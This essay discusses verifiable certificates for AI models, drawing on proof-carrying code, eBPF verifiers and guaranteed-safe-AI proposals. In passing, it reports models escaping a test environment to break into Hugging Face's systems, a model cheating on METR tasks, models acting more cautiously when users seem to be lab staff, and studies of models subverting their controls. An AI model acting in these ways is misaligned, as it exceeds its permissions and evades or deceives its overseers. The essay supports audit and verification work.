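# Shipping AI models with certificates that third parties can check cheaply

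## What a certificate for an AI model would be

In computer science, a certificate is data that comes with a program and lets anyone confirm one stated claim about it by running a much smaller program, called a checker. The best-known use is proof-carrying code, a 1996 scheme in which the producer ships a program with a formal proof that it meets the consumer's safety rules. The consumer checks the proof before running the program, and does not have to know or trust the producer. Denney and Jensen (2009), in *Proceedings of the Third International Workshop on Proof-Carrying Code and Software Certification*, described certificates as evidence about a property of the code itself, which any user or third party can check independently.

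In an outside audit of an AI model, the auditor has to trust much of what the developer provides, and the public has to trust the auditor. If developers could ship models with certificates, a buyer or regulator could check a safety claim with little effort and without having to trust anyone. Whether that is possible depends heavily on the claim, and also on what kind of thing an AI model is.

### Neural networks and weights

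The models are neural networks, which turn one list of numbers into another through a long calculation done in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative number with zero. With weights 0.5 and −1 and inputs 2 and 3, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the unit's output is 0. In a language model, the input numbers represent text, and the output is a probability for every word or fragment of a word that could come next. Software picks a word or fragment, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

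Training, not a programmer, sets a model's weights. It starts from random values, runs the network on examples, and repeatedly adjusts each weight in whatever direction slightly improves the output. The largest models have trillions of weights. The program that does the multiplying is fairly short, and the same program could run a model that writes poems or one that breaks into servers. The two would differ only in their weights, which nobody yet knows how to read the way a programmer reads source code. The weights are also the developer's most valuable secret, so outsiders rarely get access to them.

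### What an outside auditor can do today

An outsider can send questions to a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), read what the developer has written about it and, in a few recent cases, work inside the developer's offices.

Sending questions to a model is by far the most common way to examine it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Some get more, such as METR (2026), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. When METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version, the raw text of the model's reasoning and written answers to a questionnaire. But METR reached the model only through an API, an interface that passes text to and from the company's computers, so it had to assume that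 the model answering was the one OpenAI named. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before it appeared.

Documents fill some of the gaps. In an earlier test, of GPT-5, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made the evaluators more confident that their measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). This is sensible practice, but it still relies on OpenAI's own answers.

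*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases of on-site work, which began in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI after some of its models had escaped their test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

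A larger round followed in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives Transluce's terms. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's own evaluations. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A researcher who spoke to NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that none of the assessors can see the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent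 Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by early December Apollo's head of research was saying OpenAI had cut the scope to "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI disputes this.

Even generous access for auditors does not help the public much if the evidence stays private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can see the conclusions but have to take METR's word for the redacted evidence. More audits are planned. Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work.

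An auditor today mostly takes it on trust that customers get the same model the auditor tested, that training went the way the developer describes, and that the developer has handed over all the files that matter. The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same and changed only who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models' answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI lab.

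### Why checking can cost less than finding

The numbers 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime, because anyone can multiply them and get 8,051. Without the pair, someone might try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would reach 83, the twenty-third prime, before a division left no remainder. The check is equally reliable whether the pair came from a week on a supercomputer, a lucky guess or a known liar. As numbers get bigger, finding the factors becomes enormously harder than checking them, and much of the encryption on the internet relies on this difference. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product.

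The number 8,053 is prime. A pair of factors can't prove this, because the claim is that no such pair exists. Most safety claims about AI are similar. One bad output is enough to show that a model can misbehave, but the claim that it never does covers every possible input, and there are far too many to try.

A certificate for a claim of that sort generally has to be a proof. In a formal proof, the author writes out every step in a fixed logical language, so a machine can check each step against a short list of permitted moves without understanding the subject. People write such proofs with proof assistants, such as the popular Lean and Rocq. A proof assistant is a large piece of software with many features, including automated proof search, but only a small core, called the kernel, determines whether a proof is accepted. The kernel checks the steps one at a time, and in some systems it is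 less than a thousand lines of code. The search for a proof can therefore take a lot of computation and use unreliable methods, including an AI, because the kernel will still reject a faulty proof. This assumes that the kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false claim.

In the volume that Denney and Jensen edited, Juan Chen of Microsoft Research described a working 200,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. The compiler adds information to its output that lets a checker confirm that the machine code obeys certain safety rules. Checking took about 2% as long as compiling. The added information was about 36% of the size of the code and data, which Chen believed was the best result so far. Certificates for neural networks may not achieve similar figures, and some true claims may have no proof of manageable size.

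### Signatures, test reports, safety cases and approvals

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that drafts discharge letters. The seller could offer several kinds of assurance that people easily confuse with a certificate.

One is a digital signature, a number that the seller computes from the file with a secret key and that anyone can verify with a matching public one. From a valid signature the hospital learns that the file came from whoever holds the key and that nobody altered it on the way. It learns nothing about whether the model is any good, since a seller can sign a dangerous model as easily as a safe one. (Web engineers muddy the water by using the word "certificate" for a signed statement of a website's identity.)

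A test report records what the model did on the inputs somebody tried. If the model handled 500 sample letters well, the hospital has some reason to expect it will handle the next one well, but no guarantee. The score can also be less reliable than it looks. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat on the tasks. It had detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run in the same test set-up.

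A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written them. A good one would address things the hospital cares about that no test measures, such as who reads the letters before they go out. But people have to judge the argument, and competent people disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed a written risk argument of this general kind. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Denney and Jensen count safety cases as certificates, which is reasonable if the purpose is to let outsiders examine the evidence. It is less helpful for saving the examiner work, because that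 requires evidence a program can accept or reject without human judgement.

A regulator's approval shows the hospital that an authority examined the product and was satisfied at the time, which may be all the law requires. How much it reveals about the product depends on how thoroughly the authority examined it. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about regimes that rely too much on the maker's own certification. They also warn that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

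The hospital would learn from a certificate that one exactly worded claim is true of one exactly identified model, provided the checker is sound. This is narrower than most of the above, but much more certain. If the claim is that no letter will ever exceed 400 words, the hospital can rely on that limit, but the letters may still recommend the wrong drug.

### Five claims a developer might make

The claims that a buyer or auditor might want a certificate for vary a great deal. These five cover most of the range.

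- Robustness: the network's outputs stay within a bound for every input in some set. For instance, a network that reads road signs labels a particular photograph "stop", and would still do so after any change to the picture that alters no pixel's brightness by more than 1% of the full range.
- Training: these weights came from this data and this procedure. A developer publishes a list of documents and a training program, and claims that running the program on those documents, and on nothing else, produced the model. The words "nothing else" carry most of the value for, say, an author who wants to know whether a book was in there.
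- Test score: these weights scored this much on this test. The finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reached a given score on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite of software tasks, under a given rule about cheating.
- Identity: users are getting answers from these weights. A customer who pays for a developer's best model receives that model's answers, and no routing service has quietly substituted a cheaper one.
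- Harm: the model will not cause a stated harm in the world. After the Hugging Face incident, an obvious candidate is that no agent running on these weights will break into another company's computers.

The harm claim is the one most people want. It differs from the other claims because it refers to other companies, their computers and what counts as breaking in, none of which are in the weights.

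The identity claim is much more modest, and developers are already working on it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model by publishing a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then prove that each response came from that model. This matters for audits as well as for customers. Researchers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* gave the problem considerable attention, partly because an auditor who knows which version is running can tell whether old test results still apply.

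### What "cheaply" means

A check can take less effort than redoing the work, or it can cost less than hiring people to investigate. Checks meet only one of these standards more often than one might expect.

If checking a certificate for a test score takes as much computation as running the test, an auditor with access to the model might as well run the test. For the identity claim, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that customers cannot feasibly rerun a large model on their own machines. For the training claim, redoing the work means repeating the whole training run. In each case the auditor or customer would also need the weights or the data, which the developer is unlikely to hand over. Checking a useful certificate should therefore take a small fraction of the original computation, and preferably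 should not require the weights or the data.

Most of the cost of a conventional audit is skilled labour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months, to study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or the controls on them. METR's first visit to Anthropic took three person-weeks. A certificate that took a day of computing to check and a week of an expert's time to read the exact wording of the claim would be cheap by comparison, even if the check took at least as much computing as the original work. The auditor can repeat the check for each new version of the model if the developer supplies a new certificate.

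However, the comparison is fair only for the claim on the certificate. METR's employee at Anthropic found vulnerabilities that nobody had known to ask about, and checking a certificate does not reveal such vulnerabilities.

Neither measure includes the cost of producing the certificate, so a certificate can be very cheap to check and still cost more to make than any developer will pay. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times.

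## How proof-carrying code works

In the original proof-carrying code system, a computer took 5 to 10 seconds to write a proof and at most a few milliseconds to check it. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) built the system for an operating system's kernel, the part with full access to the computer's memory. (In this section, "kernel" always has this meaning, which is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel.) Some programs run much faster inside the kernel than outside it, but a faulty or malicious one can overwrite anything in memory, so there must be a good reason to accept a stranger's code.

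### The safety policy

The consumer moves first. The kernel's designers write down what counts as safe and publish it, and anyone who wants to run code inside the kernel has to prove that the code complies. This safety policy has three parts:

- A verification-condition generator, which is a procedure that turns a program into a logical formula, the safety predicate. If the formula is true, the program is safe.
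- A set of axioms: the rules of logic and arithmetic that a proof may use.
- A precondition, which describes the state of the machine when the kernel starts the program. The kernel guarantees this part, so the producer can take it as given.

To work out what the generator should require, Necula and Lee imagined a stricter version of their processor, a DEC Alpha. The imaginary machine runs the same instructions as the real one, but before each read or write it checks that the program has permission to use that address. If a check fails, the machine gets stuck. A program is safe if it never gets stuck. The real Alpha performs no such checks, but it doesn't need them once somebody has proved that they would all succeed, so the code can run at full speed.

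### A seven-instruction program

The paper's worked example is a kernel that keeps a table with one entry for each user's process. Each entry has a tag and, 8 bytes after it, a data word. Users can install small programs in the kernel to work on their own entries. A program may read its entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero, and it may never change the tag. It also may not use other users' entries or certain reserved registers (small storage slots in the processor).

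When the kernel starts such a program, it puts the address of the tag in register r0. The precondition is that r0 holds a valid 64-bit number, that the program may read addresses r0 and r0 + 8, and that it may write to r0 + 8 if the tag is not zero.

The example program adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits it.

| Step | What the instruction does | What the safety policy requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
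| 1 | Puts r0 + 8, the address of the data word, in r1 | Nothing |
| 2 | Loads the data word into r0 | r0 + 8 is readable |
| 3 | Loads the tag, at address r1 − 8, into r2 | r1 − 8 is readable |
| 4 | Adds 1 to r0 | Nothing |
| 5 | Jumps to step 7 if r2 is zero | Nothing, but there are now two cases |
| 6 | Writes r0 to the address in r1 | r1 is writable |
| 7 | Returns to the kernel | Nothing |

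Necula and Lee deliberately made the program awkward. It overwrites r0 with the data, does the addition before it is clear whether the result will be needed, and reaches the tag by going 8 bytes forward and then 8 back. Programmers and compilers use tricks like these for speed, and the example shows that they don't prevent a proof.

The generator starts at the last instruction and works backwards. The return in step 7 requires nothing. The write in step 6 requires that r1 be writable. Because of the jump in step 5, this requirement applies only when r2 is not zero. Step 4 changes r0, which the formula does not mention yet, so the formula stays the same. Step 3 adds the requirement that r1 − 8 be readable, and replaces r2 in the formula with "whatever memory holds at r1 − 8". Step 2 adds that r0 + 8 must be readable. Finally, step 1 replaces r1 with r0 + 8 throughout. What remains is a statement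 about the starting state alone. For every value of r0 and every state of memory that satisfy the precondition:

- r0 + 8 is readable;
- r0 + 8 − 8 is readable;
- if the word at r0 + 8 − 8 is not zero, r0 + 8 is writable.

This is the safety predicate. It matches the precondition except that it has r0 + 8 − 8 where the precondition has r0. The two are equal in ordinary arithmetic, but numbers on the Alpha wrap around to zero at 2^64, so the axiom that lets a proof cancel the 8s applies only if r0 was already a valid 64-bit number, which the precondition guarantees. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, found the whole proof by itself.

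### Checking the proof, and tampering with it

The producer sends the code and the proof. The consumer runs the generator again on the code it received rather than relying on the producer for the formula. Necula explained in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that the producer computes the formula to prove it, while the consumer computes it to make sure that the proof is about this code.

The consumer then checks the proof by type-checking, the method a compiler for a typed language uses to reject a program that tries to multiply a number by a name. Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a language in which every proof has a type that corresponds to the formula it proves. If the proof has the right type, it is valid. The checker took about five pages of C code, and the method is simple enough that a programmer who distrusts that code can write a replacement.

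The file for the example is about 340 bytes long. The first 45 bytes are the code, the next 175 are a table for decoding the proof, and the last 120 are the proof. Checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

Suppose an attacker intercepts the file and deletes step 5, so that the program always writes to the data word. The consumer recomputes the formula, which now requires r0 + 8 to be writable whatever the tag is. The enclosed proof doesn't prove that, so the kernel rejects the program. The attacker can't construct a new proof, because the precondition allows writing only when the tag is not zero. Altering the proof doesn't help, since the type-checker will find either a bad step or a proof of some other formula.

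An attacker can get an altered program past the check only if the new formula still has a valid proof, and in that case the program is still safe. For example, the attacker could change step 4 to add 2 instead of 1. The formula doesn't include the amount added, so it stays the same, and the kernel accepts the program with the old proof. The program now computes the wrong sum, which the policy doesn't prohibit, but it still writes the result only where it has permission to write.

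### Four packet filters

The main experiment used packet filters, small programs that look at each packet of data arriving from a network and decide whether it should go to an application. They suit the method because they are short, they run thousands of times a minute, and users want to supply their own.

Necula and Lee took their safety rules from the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), then the standard way of running filters safely. A filter may read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and may write only to the scratch area. It must leave the reserved registers alone and may jump only forwards, which guarantees that it finishes. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand and measured them on a 175-megahertz Alpha.

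| Packets accepted | Instructions | File size (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP and address-lookup (ARP) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets, the kind that carry web pages, for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The kernel pays for the check once, when it loads the filter, and then saves a little time on every packet. For the TCP filter, the paper reports how many packets it took for the savings to cover the cost:

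- 1,200 packets against BPF, in which the kernel interprets the filter one instruction at a time and checks each memory access. BPF filters were about ten times slower.
- 10,500 packets against filters in the safe part of Modula-3, a programming language whose compiler inserts checks where it can't rule out an error.
- 28,000 packets against software fault isolation, which adds checks to the finished machine code. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster.

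The test packets came from a network at Carnegie Mellon University that carried about 1,000 packets a second. At that rate, the time saved in running the filter makes up for the time spent on the check after about one second compared with BPF, ten seconds compared with Modula-3 and half a minute compared with fault isolation. The comparison with fault isolation is the fairest, since both versions started from the same hand-tuned code. Some of the advantage over Modula-3 probably comes from the hand-tuning, which has little to do with proofs.

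These filters were also unusually easy to prove safe. Necula and Lee admitted that their theorem prover was a toy. At first it sometimes got stuck until someone added a fact such as "if a number is greater than zero, it is at least zero", but it soon handled most practical filters unaided, largely because the filters contain no loops. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, which is a statement that holds on every pass through the loop. Necula's main example in 1997 was a routine that adds up the numbers in a list, with the invariant that one register holds a list of the right type and another holds an integer. That invariant is easy to guess, but many are not, and the prover could not find them. For a loop that computes a checksum, Necula and Lee had to write the invariant by hand. The resulting file was 1,610 bytes and took 3.6 milliseconds to check, and the routine ran twice as fast as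 the operating system's own version.

No procedure can decide every safety predicate. A producer who cannot complete a proof can insert a run-time check at the difficult point, which makes the proof easier but slows the program. Proofs can also, in principle, grow exponentially with the length of the program. Necula and Lee had not seen this happen, and expected it mostly in programs with long sequences of conditionals and no loops in between. They thought such programs were rare because people find them hard to understand. A neural network is such a program, because each unit that replaces negative numbers with zero is a conditional, and a large network has an enormous number of them.

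### From proofs to types and signatures

Necula and Lee suggested that compilers write the proofs. If the source language rules out certain errors, the compiler has most of what it needs to prove that the machine code is free of them too. Several groups built such certifying compilers. Juan Chen's, a late and large example, has 200,000 lines. In the late 1990s, Greg Morrisett and colleagues at Cornell University developed a closely related method, typed assembly language. The compiler labels the machine code with the type of data that each register holds at each point, and the consumer type-checks the labels. This method needs no separate proof, but the labels can express fewer safety rules than a general logic.

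The most widely used descendant of proof-carrying code is probably in Java. A Java system checks the types in a program's bytecode, a compact code for an imaginary processor, before running it. Since 2006 Java compilers have put a table of types into the file, so that the checker can confirm the types in one pass instead of working them out. The table serves as a certificate, though it covers only simple rules. Two objections that Necula and Lee raised in 1996 still apply. Java's types cannot express the rule about the tag and the data word, and Java has to check array bounds while the program runs.

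For most software from strangers, however, the industry settled on digital signatures. Necula and Lee had expected signatures to be faster to check than proofs and much faster to produce. But Necula thought they were weak, because even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. Signing most likely prevailed because it requires so little work. Nobody has to define safety or find an invariant, and the same signature scheme works for a printer driver and a video game. If something goes wrong, users also know which company to complain to, and the key can be revoked.

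The Linux kernel accepts small programs written for eBPF, a much-extended descendant of BPF that companies use for networking and monitoring, and checks that each one is safe before running it. Some users still wanted signatures, to make sure that only approved programs could load. *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected* (Alden, 2025) reports that Linux 6.18 added signing for eBPF programs. The system adjusts each program to the version of the kernel it will run on, so the code that the kernel loads differs from the code on disk and a signature on the file no longer matches. The solution was to sign a small loader program, which then checks a fingerprint of the real one.

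### Proofs return to the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel has a component called the verifier, which must check that each eBPF program is safe without a proof from the person who submitted it. By 2021 the verifier had grown to about 10,000 lines of code, and Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021), in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers*, counted ten published security flaws in it that year.

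An earlier flaw, from 2018, arose because the verifier did two operations in the wrong order. A program took the number 2^32, kept only its last 32 bits, which are all zero, and shifted the result 31 places to the right, which gives 0. The verifier shifted first and then removed the extra bits, which gives 2. The program then subtracted 2 and used the result as a position in an array. The verifier calculated that the program would write to the start of the array, but the program actually wrote two bytes before the start.

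The verifier also rejects many safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that stores two records in an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up n bytes and the program limits the second to 800 − n, so they always fit. But the verifier tracks the range of each quantity separately. It finds that n and 800 − n can each be as large as 800, adds the two maximums to get 1,600, and rejects the program. A proof that the records fit takes 33 steps and 852 bytes.

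Nelson and colleagues tried to replace the verifier's work with proofs written in Lean. In their prototype, ExoBPF, most of the proof showed that a verifier they had written in Lean was correct for all programs. This part was 28 megabytes and took 7.5 seconds to check. The part about one example program was 8 kilobytes and took another 1.3 seconds. They suggested that caching could reduce this overhead, presumably by saving the general part. According to Cai and colleagues, however, the project ended because the proofs were so large. *VEP* (2025) describes another approach, in which programmers annotate their source code and tools turn the annotations into something a small checker can confirm.

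The most developed attempt keeps the verifier and requires a proof only when the verifier is about to reject a program. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, submitted it to the Linux developers under the name BCF. The kernel sends the user the exact condition under which the program would do harm. The user's computer then runs a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints. If no values satisfy the condition, the solver produces a proof of this, which the kernel checks before continuing. The kernel does not have to trust the solver, which has more than 500,000 lines of code, because it checks the proof with a checker of about 5,000 lines.

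With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had rejected without it. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took about three seconds to check. Even a simple fact can need a long proof. In one of Sun's examples, a calculation can only give 0 or −134, and the proof that it never gives −136 has 715 steps.

Alexei Starovoitov, who helps maintain this part of Linux, replied that many of the rejected programs looked alike, and asked what gaps the verifier had beyond the three in the research paper. Sun answered that the 512 were left after removing duplicates from 1,588 files, and gave more examples that small improvements to the verifier would not easily fix. Starovoitov's question is fair, because if a few patterns cause most of the rejections, it may be simpler to extend the verifier to handle those patterns than to add a proof checker to the kernel.

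A year later, Cai and colleagues tried to prove that BCF's checker was sound and found 13 bugs. In some cases, the checker accepted the conclusion of a proof step without checking it. Another bug was a rule for comparing products that is correct for ordinary whole numbers but not for computer integers, which wrap around. For instance, 64 × 2 is −128 in signed 8-bit arithmetic. The axiom about r0 + 8 − 8 in the 1996 paper has a condition to handle wraparound, but BCF's rule lacked one. Cai and colleagues used this bug to build a 13-step certificate that the checker would accept as proof of any claim.

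Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof of its own soundness and is also somewhat faster. About 99% of the certificates in their kernel tests took 12 or 13 millionths of a second to check. The proofs about Keel itself took much more work. Connecting the C code to the mathematical description alone required more than 65,000 lines. AI tools (Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon) helped write the proofs, and Lean checked them.

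A group in Munich is working on certificates that would do more of the verifier's job. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype in which the certificate supplies the loop invariants, so the kernel only has to confirm them. The prototype handles a subset of eBPF so far. One of the main open problems is the safety policy. eBPF programs can call many kernel functions, each with its own rules, and someone would have to write all these rules down exactly and update them as Linux changes.

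### The argument for AI models, in seven premises

For a buyer or regulator to rely on a stranger's AI model in the way that a kernel relies on a stranger's packet filter, seven things have to be true:

1. The consumer can state the safety policy exactly.
2. Someone can find a proof that the model obeys it.
3. The proof is small enough to send and to check.
4. The consumer can check the proof without holding the weights.
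5. The model that the consumer checked is the model that runs.
6. The checker is sound.
7. Someone has a reason to ask for the certificate, and the developer has a reason to supply it.

Packet filters met premises 4 and 5 automatically. The kernel could read the whole program, and nobody objected because a 28-instruction filter contained little worth keeping secret. The kernel then ran the same code it had checked, on its own processor. An AI developer usually keeps the weights private and runs the model on its own computers, so the consumer sees neither the object that the proof is about nor the machine that it runs on. Even on Linux, running exactly what was checked now takes some care, because the kernel translates eBPF programs into machine code after checking them. Fink lists the relationship between the two versions as a matter for discussion.

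Writing the policy, finding the proofs and keeping them small took some work, but not much. BPF already defined what a safe filter was, and the rules covered only memory addresses, jumps and registers. Because the filters had no loops, a toy theorem prover could find the proofs in seconds. Every file was about a kilobyte or smaller. None of these advantages automatically carries over to a model with trillions of weights, or to a claim about harm in the world.

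Even for filters, ensuring that the checker was sound took work. Necula and Lee kept their checker to five pages so that people could read it, but the consumer also had to trust the generator and the axioms. BCF's bugs suggest that a lot can go wrong in a much longer checker.

People who wrote filters had strong reasons to supply proofs. They wanted their filters to run fast inside the kernel, the kernel could reject any filter without a proof, and the extra speed made up for the time spent checking the proof in half a minute or less. An AI developer can already sell access to a model without a certificate, and a certificate would not make the model any faster. The developer would need some other reason to supply one, such as a law or a customer large enough to insist on it.

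## Which safety claims can be stated exactly enough to prove

The safety policy for packet filters was short because it covered only memory addresses, jumps and registers. To certify a claim about an AI model, someone first has to write it as a formula in which every symbol has an exact meaning. This can be done for claims about robustness, training, test scores and identity, but nobody knows how to do it for harm in general. The formula sometimes covers less than the English sentence seems to.

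### The five claims as formulas

Let W be a model's weights, x an input, r the random numbers that a language model uses to pick its words, and M(W, x, r) the output. The same W, x and r always give the same output, provided the computer adds numbers in the same order.

| Claim | Formula | Other symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | For every picture x in which each pixel is within 0.01 of the same pixel in p, M(W, x) = "stop" | p is the original photograph, with brightness from 0 to 1 |
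| Training | Train(D, r) = W | Train is the training program, D the list of documents and r the random numbers used in training |
| Test score | The average of Grade(q, M(W, q, r)) over all questions q is at least k | Grade is the marking program and k the score |
| Identity | Fingerprint(W) = c, and M(W, x, r) = y | c is the fingerprint that the developer published and y the answer that the user received |
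| Harm | For every state of the world s, and all x and r, Outcome(s, M(W, x, r)) contains no break-in | Outcome is whatever happens in the world after the model's output |

The first four formulas refer only to files and computations, so someone with all the files and unlimited time could settle them by running programs. This includes robustness, which covers every slightly altered picture. In a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, each pixel can take up to five values within the limit, so the number of pictures to try can have more than 700 digits. Nobody could try them all, but the claim has an exact meaning for each one.

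However, the robustness formula is about one photograph and has no symbol for "stop sign". It does not cover a sticker on the sign, which changes a few pixels by much more than 1%. To cover stop signs in general, someone would have to define, in terms of pixels, which pictures show one, and with that definition they would hardly need a neural network to recognize them.

The training formula captures "nothing else" only if Train and r contain no hidden data. A developer could paste a book into the training program, or start from weights that another company had trained on it. The claim therefore has to identify the program exactly and require random starting weights. An author can then search D for the book, but still has to decide whether a forum post that quotes three chapters counts as including it.

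The test-score claim depends largely on how Grade works. If a program can check the answers, there is no difficulty. If another AI model marks them, the formula can include that model's weights, but a proof would then show only that this model gave these marks. Someone would also have to turn METR's rule about cheating into a program.

The identity formula covers one answer at a time. A claim that no customer ever got a different model would cover every server the company runs, so it would depend partly on facts about the world.

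Every part of the harm formula depends on the world. If an agent sends a request to a company's server, whether this is a break-in depends on the software on that server and on what its owner has permitted. The same request could be a crime one day and a paid security test the next. The claim therefore can't be proved from the weights alone.

### Hardware that runs only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to extend proof-carrying code from one operating system to every powerful machine. The chips that run AI models would run only programs that came with a proof that they met the chip's specification. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would have similar rules, called provable contracts, which secure hardware would check before the machine acts. An AI could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker. The appeal is that even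 a superintelligent AI can't prove something false.

Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that uses an AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their proposal, the design software would release only designs that were provably safe for humans. The DNA synthesiser wouldn't run without a proof, and the drones wouldn't take off without one. These checks require a formula for "safe for humans", which Tegmark and Omohundro don't give. They want people to write the specifications, with an AI helping to make sure nothing is missing.

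Tegmark and Omohundro also don't expect the proved programs to be neural networks, which look "far too messy" inside to verify easily. A network would learn to do a task, and an AI would then turn what the network had learned into ordinary code. They think this need not make the program slower, because the special strength of neural networks is that they are easy to train, and ordinary code can run a finished algorithm just as well. But they admit that an AI might have to reach human level before it could write out all its own knowledge as code, which may be too late. The alternative is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers (or another AI) work out from the weights what algorithm a network uses.

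Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety must exist. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. Computers also have a finite number of states. They conclude that if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to violate the safety rule, and a powerful AI may well find it.

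If a safety claim about the computer alone is true, it seems to be provable, although the proof might list more states than anyone could ever check. For a claim about viruses and people, the axioms have to describe viruses and people. If the description is too loose, the proof may fail because the axioms allow a situation that could never happen. If the description is wrong, a proof may exist even though the system is dangerous.

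### A model of the world, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, tackle the description of the world directly. The 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the British research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked, has funded a programme along these lines. A guaranteed safe system in their sense needs three components:

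- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. In the harm formula, it would supply the Outcome function.
- A safety specification, which says mathematically which effects are acceptable. It would supply the definition of a break-in.
- A verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The best case is a formal proof. Otherwise it may be an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate with enough computation.

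Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked, not by how likely it is to work.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
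| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess safety | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A trained generator of causal models, which people can test against known ones | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited, easily formalised properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
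| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
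| 7 | – | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | – | – | A reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, which a proof can put at zero |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Most testing by outside evaluators today would probably fall between levels 1 and 4. Necula and Lee's packet filters would score about a 3 for the specification and a 9 for the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people can read the short proof checker instead of the proof.

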